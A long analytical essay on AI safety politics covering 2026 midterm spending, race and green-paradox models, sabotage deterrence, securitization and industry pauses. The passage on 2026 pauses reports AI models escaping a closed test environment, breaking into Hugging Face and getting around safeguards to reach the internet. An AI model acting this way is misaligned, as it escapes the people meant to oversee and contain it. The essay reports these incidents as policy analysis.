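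The charge that AI safety advocates are Anthropic's agents has some basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. People who get arrested outside Anthropic's offices are hard to portray as its agents, so radicals are less vulnerable to this charge than moderates.

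Until recently, insults like "doomer" were mostly confined to online arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) described online debate as increasingly "tribal", with the two sides calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". In September 2026, President Trump attacked Anthropic's Dario Amodei for his warnings about AI, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*. Trump also called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*), echoing his long-standing claim that climate change is a hoax.

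That looks like the first step in climate change becoming a partisan issue, but not all of Trump's party has followed him. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Democrats had no shared position to set against Trump's, and Rothschild described them as "all over the map".

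### AI in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to shape the new Congress. Leading the Future wants light AI regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

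Both networks have one arm for each party. Neither the industry nor its opponents wanted to depend on a single party winning.

The most expensive fight was inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. The industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

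After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

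Data centers, meanwhile, were a major campaign issue. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, nearly twice the AI super PACs' total spending. Voters backed restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Ruddock (2026) noted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions.

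Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centers helped them. How much it helped is unclear. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters, but many Republicans who kept their seats may have been boosters too. Republicans also lost seats for many reasons. Democrats were ahead by 12 points in Quinnipiac's September poll and led on the cost of living and the economy, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost.

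The result could push the parties apart or together. Republicans might decide that defending data centers is a losing position. Ohio's Jon Husted seemed to when he sponsored a bill to protect electricity customers from the costs, though the bill failed and he still lost. But most of the Republicans who lost came from competitive states and districts. Those who remain come disproportionately from safe seats, where the main danger is a primary and a president's displeasure matters more. Democrats, meanwhile, have seen that they can win by a lot while attacking an AI industry close to Trump, and they are likely to attack it again in 2028.

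### Quiet lobbying or open conflict

Advocates draw opposite lessons from this. Leicht thinks that mass campaigning will waste the cross-party support that already exists, partly because politicians can answer a vague public demand for AI regulation with policies that do little for safety. In the midterms, for example, several Ohio towns banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. The bans responded to voters, but a company can build elsewhere and train the same system.

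The rival view draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that the losing side in a private dispute should try to widen it, because the outcome depends on who gets involved. Companies with money and access do well in quiet negotiations over little-known bills, but a public fight brings in people who side against them. On this view, cross-party agreement among voters who never think about AI is worth little, because no politician will lose a seat for ignoring it.

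The record of quiet lobbying is mixed. Over a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and this work put people in laboratories, think tanks and the federal government. New York passed Bores's law, but Congress passed nothing comparable. When the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety marketing group, asked the public about its worries, extinction came last, behind job losses and harm to human relationships.

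Schattschneider's argument is about conflict, though, and conflict doesn't have to follow party lines. The ballot measures set residents against developers and passed easily in places that vote Republican. The 99 senators who voted down the ban on state AI laws were on the same side of a loud public dispute. Advocates can therefore accept that the issue needs public conflict and still care a great deal about who is on each side. A campaign against the companies might keep the support of Bannon's audience, but one that demanded a halt regardless of what China did probably wouldn't.

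The damage a radical campaign could do also depends on whether AI will become a partisan issue anyway. If the president and the fights over data centers are going to split the parties by 2028, cross-party support is worth using now, and advocates have less to lose from such a campaign. If that support could last for years, driving away one party would do much more damage. Climate change became partisan without help from radicals, which suggests AI will too, but the dozen Republicans who broke with Trump are evidence that cross-party support could last.

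### What caused the gap?

A partisan gap over AI exists, but nobody has shown that extreme measures caused any of it. The simplest explanation for the 13-point gap on regulation is that Republicans tend to like regulation in general less than Democrats do. The president is an obvious possible cause of the larger gaps on speed and danger, since both the YouGov and the AP-NORC surveys took place in the two weeks after his attacks on Amodei. But without earlier surveys that asked the same questions, it's impossible to tell how much of those gaps existed before the attacks. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with other countries important, which gives them a separate reason to be less concerned about the pace of AI development.

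Largely local grievances over data centers explain the clearest division in Congress. Fear of job losses explains it less well, since similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a priority.

Radicals may have contributed indirectly, since years of talk about certain extinction may have made it easier to use words like "hoax" and "doomer". A White House adviser had already used "doomer" after the April attack. But in September Trump targeted the head of one of the largest AI companies, who had asked for a slower pace and for regulation. If such a moderate request was enough to provoke him, he would probably have found an opponent even without any blockades.

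Extreme demands may be more dangerous after the midterms than before. An incoming Democratic governor has already asked for a halt to data center construction, and Democrats who won on that issue will be the most receptive to a group that wants to halt AI itself. If they adopt that demand and Republicans don't, a freeze on AI will be associated with the Democratic Party, which it wasn't in 2026.

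## How calls for a halt could speed development or push it into secret

The companies and governments developing AI also hear calls to halt it. They might hurry to finish first, carry on while a more cautious rival slows down, or move the work somewhere nobody can inspect it. Any of these could bring dangerous AI sooner, even if the campaign won over the public and both political parties.

### Moving before the ban arrives

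The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described how a climate policy could raise emissions, an effect he called the green paradox. If owners of oil and coal expect a government to tax or ban fossil fuels later, the fuel they keep in the ground loses value, so they sell more of it now.

Suppose many competing owners hold 100 barrels of oil between them, pumping costs nothing, and they can sell this year or next. The price in each year is $150 minus the number of barrels sold that year. Without a policy, they sell 50 barrels a year at $100, because if either year paid better they would shift sales into it. If the government announces a tax of $20 a barrel starting next year, the owners sell 60 barrels this year at $90 and 40 next year at $110, of which they keep $90. Emissions this year rise by a fifth, but the total over both years stays the same. If the government announces a complete ban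 starting next year, the owners sell all 100 barrels this year at $50. In reality, some oil is too expensive to pump at that price and would stay in the ground, so a ban could still reduce total emissions.

An AI company could face a similar choice. Say a new model is worth 100 to the company if it trains it now, and 110 if it first spends a year on better safeguards. With no risk of a ban, the company would wait. But if there is a chance p that a ban arrives during that year, waiting is worth 110 × (1 − p), which is less than 100 once p is more than one in eleven. Even an unlikely ban could therefore make a fairly careful company hurry.

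The clearest evidence of this behavior comes from forestry. American law restricts logging where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests, and this protected bird prefers old pines. Lueck and Michael (2003) found that North Carolina landowners close to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them younger. In an example from AI, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. Those controls came that October.

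The evidence on fossil fuels themselves is weaker. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied an American law, passed in 1990, that limited sulfur pollution from power plants starting in 1995. Coal prices fell between those years, as Sinn's theory predicts. But they found only some indication that plants burned more coal, and none that plants switched to higher-sulfur coal.

The main objection to applying the theory to AI is that companies have little development they could bring forward. An oil owner holds some oil back to sell later, whereas an AI company in a race already trains the best models it can with the chips it has. An expected ban could still lead the company to stockpile chips, skip some safety tests or start a large training run before the cutoff.

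The expectation of a ban should discourage long-term investment. If a data center costs $10 billion and would return $12 billion, it isn't worth building if investors see more than a one in six chance that a ban will leave it idle. So the expectation of a ban could speed up this year's training but slow down the construction that later training depends on. The effect depends heavily on how much notice companies get, and a treaty that takes years to negotiate gives them plenty. MIRI's draft would reduce the reward for stockpiling chips, since it would put existing chips under monitoring too.

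### Advertising the prize

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a person. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A warning that a technology could overpower humanity also implies that whoever managed to control it would be extremely powerful, and some people who hear the warning will want that control.

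The history partly supports Altman. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 partly because Google had bought DeepMind and they feared what it would do with the technology. Several OpenAI staff later left, largely over safety, and founded Anthropic.

But Altman had an obvious interest in making his best-known critic look responsible for the race, and DeepMind might have found funding anyway. These effects also didn't come from a demand for a halt, since Yudkowsky hoped in those years to build a safe superintelligence himself. His warnings also drew people into safety research.

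Warnings are also probably too late to advertise AI to investors, who already know how valuable the technology could be and would learn nothing new about that from a march outside OpenAI. Roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to the AI narrative, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the United States built one. The letter at first led to little more than a committee and a small research grant. The full American project followed a 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible, so evidence that the weapon would work seems to have mattered more than the letter's warning. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned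 that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Warnings can also make restraint easier by making the racers aware that they could lose everything. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how. In a simple version, two players each commit to developing AI safely or unsafely. If both are safe, each gets 59. If only one is safe, that player gets 5.4 and the other gets 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out the unsafe player's winnings. If both are unsafe, each gets 68 unless a disaster wipes out that player's winnings.

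When the risk of disaster is below about 51%, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe, because a player who switches to safety while the other doesn't does worse. Between 51% and 92%, both playing safe is also stable, and above 92% it is the only stable outcome. A warning that convinced both players the risk was 60% rather than 30% would make mutual restraint possible, though not certain.

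A bigger prize works against this. If the lone unsafe player's winnings doubled and nothing else changed, mutual safety would be stable only above a risk of about 76%. So the effect of a warning depends on whether it impresses its audience more with AI's danger or with its power. Company heads who already expect enormous profits would learn less from it about AI's power.

### Handing the lead to less careful rivals

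A halt that binds only one company or country leaves the others free to continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes this problem with a simple model. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could work if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI is safe, and if it isn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

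A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and enmity at 0.5. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower can win by choosing a level just under 0.3, which is worth almost 0.3 to it. Losing is worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the follower cuts safety and wins. Now suppose that the leader chooses 0.4. The follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, for the version in which teams know each other's capabilities,

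winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead (reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His argument matches the case of maximum enmity, where enmity is 1 and the leader can devote exactly its lead to safety. The leader can devote more when enmity is lower, because the follower doesn't want victory badly enough to take the risk.

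The bottom row of the table shows the case against halting alone. If the leader loses half its lead in a pause that does nothing for safety, the risk rises from 60% to 80%. But the formula gives a different result if the leader drops out altogether. If a third team is 0.6 behind the second, the second team now leads by 0.6, which is enough for it to be completely safe. The risk then depends on how close together the remaining teams are, and a single company that quit today would leave several strong rivals in the race.

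According to *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. A campaign for a halt is most likely to affect the enmity. The easiest reply is that a halt would let China win, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, said this even of Amodei's fairly mild proposals. If the argument over a halt convinces American officials that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, they will accept much more risk to prevent it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a measure with the opposite effect, an advance promise by companies to share extreme profits.

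Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind can work out how much safety to give up to win. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result.

Newer models suggest the opposite about the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper prompted by Amodei's call, models two firms that keep adjusting their speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading AI has exceeded a safety threshold that rises over time. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can settle into either racing or pacing themselves. They are more likely to pace themselves when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing this kind of research, reports that hidden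 capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

The difference probably comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Firms that choose repeatedly can match a rival's sprint if they see it, so the rival gains little by sprinting. Real companies adjust their plans all the time, so openness looks helpful, at least until one of them thinks it can finish before the others respond.

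The argument about rivals also assumes that they are less careful, or would do worse things with the technology. In the 2013 model, every team has the same attitude to risk, and differences in safety come only from the pressure to win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better AI model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Every company can also tell itself that the next one is worse, so almost any company could use this argument to justify continuing.

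Yudkowsky would reject the argument for a different reason. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, China would gain nothing by building it first. A government that agreed would have no reason to race. But both governments would have to believe this, because Chinese leaders who didn't would keep racing after an American halt.

### Pushing the work underground

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, to keep Iraq from getting the bomb. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting toward the option of a nuclear weapon but had no firm program to build one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed far more people and money to a secret weapons program. Iraq moved from a foreign-supplied reactor under international inspection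 to enriching uranium at undeclared sites, and inspectors didn't learn how far the program had advanced until after the 1991 Gulf War.

A credible threat to bomb data centers, such as the one Yudkowsky wants behind a treaty, could similarly encourage developers to hide and disperse their work. Smaller training runs would be easier to hide. About a thousand H100 chips could reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in roughly a month. They would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time and well over 100 megawatts of power, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites. The threat would therefore fall mainly on the largest projects and favor smaller ones, which better training methods will make more capable.

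Osirak is only one case, and others fit the pattern less well. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt its program. Even in Iraq, Saddam had no bomb by 1991, when the Gulf War ended his attempt. Osirak was also an actual attack, while a demand that no government has adopted gives nobody a reason to move a data center underground.

Treaty advocates can also point out that Osirak was under inspection when Israel bombed it, so openness had not protected Iraq. MIRI's draft treaty would spare declared facilities, making it more dangerous to hide a project than to declare it. But a government would have to trust that inspectors' reports wouldn't be used to choose targets, and Iraq's experience gives it reason to doubt that.

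### Could threats of sabotage prevent a race?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that threats of sabotage could prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they reason that any great power would try to stop a rival that came close to dominating the world with AI. It could secretly corrupt the rival's training run, attack the data center's systems with malware or, as a last resort, bomb it. Each country knows that the others could do this to its project, so none expects to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the superpowers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments say clearly what would provoke them and build data centers away from cities.

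This is a serious answer to the race model, because a large lead is useless to a country that can't finish developing the technology safely. It also doesn't require a treaty.

One objection to sabotaging a rival's AI projects is that it could start a nuclear war. A country that relies on nuclear deterrence threatens to respond to an attack, which is hard to mistake. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, using uncertain intelligence about how close the rival is. It may strike too early, or wait until only a bombing raid would work. Each government might also let a crisis get more dangerous in the hope that the other backs down first, and sometimes neither does. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear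 program in the 1960s, but neither did.

Sabotage would also give each government a reason to hide and disperse its AI projects, which would make it even harder for rivals to judge its progress.

Treaty advocates such as Scher and colleagues instead want to remove the motive to race. If the United States and China could each verify that the other's chips were monitored and that nobody was training above a shared limit, neither would need to race or strike first. The threat of force would remain, but a known violation would trigger its use, rather than a guess about a rival's progress. This seems safer than relying on sabotage alone if the verification works. The dangerous period would come before verification was in place, while governments negotiated and every company could see a limit coming.

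### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers acknowledged that, because of competition, any one lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating.

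OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of their work separately over the next few months.

| Month | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | A security incident, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had got around safeguards and reached the internet |
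| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, until at least January | Better security and alignment, with no specific incident |

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. The August pause followed a test in which OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave that incident and early test results from a model called Astra as the two reasons for the pause. Smaller training runs continued, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* noted.

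The delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September 11 the company had launched Astra and, because people were using it so heavily, had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. By then, Altman was discussing a coordinated voluntary pause with rivals.

The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down. He wanted to start with outside evaluators working inside each company, then set common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinate with governments such as China's. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, and said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

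Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his call within nine hours. Berkowitz suggests they may have had little choice, because publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. If Berkowitz is right, the prospect of a ban had the opposite effect to the one in Sinn's theory. A small oil owner sells early because it can't influence whether a tax passes, whereas a handful of large AI companies can hope to prevent a ban by showing or promising restraint.

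Not everyone joined in. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, counted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a dissenter. Mark Zuckerberg had answered the August pause with a 6,500-word essay arguing that superintelligence should be distributed as widely as possible, but the essay isn't evidence that Meta trained its models any faster. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said their proposals were otherwise just another bid for regulatory capture. Berkowitz found no comparable change in attitude in China.

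Smaller companies had a different complaint. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' concern that a slowdown would entrench the largest labs just as others were trying to catch up. This is hard to combine with the fear of handing the lead to rivals, because the critics' concern assumes a freeze that binds everyone, while the fear about rivals assumes that only the leaders pause.

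Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge on November 30. It delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

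The most visible reaction to the calls for a slower pace was imitation, though more in essays than in training schedules. OpenAI's two pauses followed its own security failures and might well have happened without any letter. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a call can change what a company does, but that call came from its own chief executive. There is no public sign that a company sped up because another had paused. Secret work is harder to rule out because it could go undetected, but Anthropic did become more open to outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that evaluators have started work there.

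None of this tests a really extreme demand. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and his rivals could agree with him without giving up their business. They might react very differently to a treaty that would close their largest data centers, especially if they had two years to prepare.

Even a mild slowdown is legally difficult for companies to arrange together, because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will require government support. Without that support, companies' lawyers may prefer that each one slow down alone and tell its rivals as little as possible. No company would then know whether the others had slowed too, which would make the slowdown harder to sustain.

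## What happens when AI risk becomes a national security matter

Warnings that AI could overpower humanity also reach defense and intelligence officials. Their job is to protect one country from others, and they can classify research, fund military projects and restrict trade with much less public debate than an ordinary law requires. If these officials take charge of AI because of such warnings, they might restrain its development, but they might also speed it up and keep it secret.

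### How something becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe the steps of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority (the securitizing actor) declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable (the referent object). If the relevant audience accepts this claim, it will tolerate exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that it would reject in normal politics.

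Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that when people are persuaded to treat something as a security threat, this shows only that the claim was persuasive, not that the danger was real. The size of a danger doesn't determine whether it is treated as a security threat either. Flu kills tens of thousands of Americans in a bad winter without disrupting normal life, while the attacks of September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people and led the United States to go to war in Afghanistan and greatly expand surveillance.

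The claim that AI could kill everyone fits securitization theory well up to a point. The scientists and company heads who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement were the securitizing actors, humanity was the referent object, and extinction was the threat. The statement didn't propose specific exceptional measures, but MIRI's draft treaty proposes some, including chip monitoring and, as a last resort, military strikes.

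There is no world government to accept the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, so the claim has to persuade several powerful national governments, each used to thinking about its own enemies. A government can agree that AI is a matter of survival but conclude that it must protect the nation from a rival's AI, rather than humanity from AI itself.

The late political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how states respond to threats to all of humanity, warned in *Existential security* (2020) that treating such threats as national security issues could make them worse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite his later finding that earlier attempts to unite states against such threats failed mainly because of great-power rivalry. They suggest that people rally more easily around a nation than around humanity because a nation has a clear opponent.

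### Accepting only half of the warning

Officials who are told that AI is powerful and dangerous may, like the founders of AI companies, be more impressed by the power than by the danger. An official who believes only that AI is powerful has no reason to restrain its development.

In a hypothetical example, a campaign reaches 100 officials who had never thought much about AI. It convinces 40 of them that AI will decide the balance of power, but only 10 of those 40 also come to believe that no country could control it. The campaign has created 10 supporters of restraint and 30 people who want their own country to build powerful AI first. It could therefore backfire without making anyone less worried about AI.

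How officials respond to a warning probably depends on where they work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages by theme in 25 texts from American government bodies, experts and the press. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.7% of the labels concerned militarization and 3.3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6% concerned militarization and 20.3% regulation. The two documents come from different administrations as well as different institutions, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But the commission, whose report mentioned China 696 times, was already treating AI as a military contest four years before the extinction statement.

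The warning led to a different response in Europe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament. The European Union has no army and was already writing a law on AI, so it had an obvious use for the warning in lawmaking rather than weapons.

Security powers can also serve safety. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report on their largest training runs. Congress had passed no AI safety law he could have used instead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such reporting is routine in industries like aviation and doesn't need a security justification. But they think a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization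 first.

Advocates of disclosure rules can leave security agencies out of AI policy, but a shutdown treaty like the one MIRI proposes needs those agencies to find hidden chips and threaten violators. Its advocates have to persuade the agencies that AI is dangerous enough to justify such powers, then hope the agencies don't use them to protect an AI program of their own.

### The race with China

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Talk alone can make countries less willing to cooperate, and it can start a race by convincing each side that the other is already racing. An actual race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and could lead to conflict.

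Talk of national security also makes regulation harder to pass. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they treat choices that could have several reasonable answers as yes-or-no questions of survival. A senator who wants companies to test their models then has to explain why testing is worth the risk of losing to China.

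Companies had commercial reasons to encourage this way of thinking, and some began doing so well before extinction warnings were common in politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defense contractors used the same argument to ask for a bigger military AI budget.

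Several officials in the second Trump administration doubt that AGI is close, and Krishnan has called the idea a harmful distraction. They still talk about beating China, but by selling American chips and software around the world rather than by building AGI first. If fear of superintelligence were the main cause of the race, officials who dismiss it should be less interested in racing.

Safety advocates did contribute to one major security policy, though. In October 2022, the United States limited sales of advanced chips to China, and Transformer cites reporting that traced much of the work to a few officials who had overlapped at a Washington research center and a White House office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the research center and is also Transformer's main funder.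 These officials were well-connected experts working through normal channels, the kind of people radicals accuse of being too cautious. Quiet advocacy can therefore also contribute to securitization, perhaps more effectively than a blockade, because security officials are more likely to listen to it.

China may also be less intent on a race than Washington assumes. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, which focuses on using AI across the economy. But talk of a race can still affect people there. When the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life harder for people in China arguing for safety measures.

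### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Warnings about extinction contributed to its founding, since Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute also formed a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse.

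The timing suggests that officials mainly wanted to drop the word "safety". A few days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British announcement also promised economic growth. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

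Alarm about extinction may have helped make "safety" unpopular, but it wasn't the only possible cause. Vance also objected to regulation in general and to what he saw as political censorship by AI. After the name change, the institute still funded research into keeping advanced systems under control, which is the problem that worries Yudkowsky. "Security" may have been a less politically risky label for that work in 2025.

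*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organizations, by talking about an arms race and speculative existential risks, have replaced the strict safety standards of fields like nuclear engineering with vaguer ones, which lets militaries adopt AI systems that would have failed the older standards. If this is right, safety advocates can make military AI more dangerous without intending to.

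### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control superhuman AI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, much as it had built the atomic bomb. He called superintelligence "a matter of national security" and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

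Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but he thought researchers could solve the problem if they had time. He reasoned that an American lead of a year or two would allow a delay of perhaps six months at the critical moment, whereas a lead of two months would not. He therefore concluded that the United States should hurry now so that it could afford to be careful later, and he dismissed a pause in a few words. Even someone who accepts both halves of the warning can support a race if they think the control problem is hard but solvable.

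Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission exists to examine the risks of America's relationship with China and had long been suspicious of Beijing. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission did not take over the AI companies, and at the end of 2026 private companies still build the leading American models.

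The government project has not started, though Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed. Meanwhile, he started an investment fund that, according to Transformer, reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centers. He may well believe everything he wrote, but he also profits if others act on it.

### China's export controls

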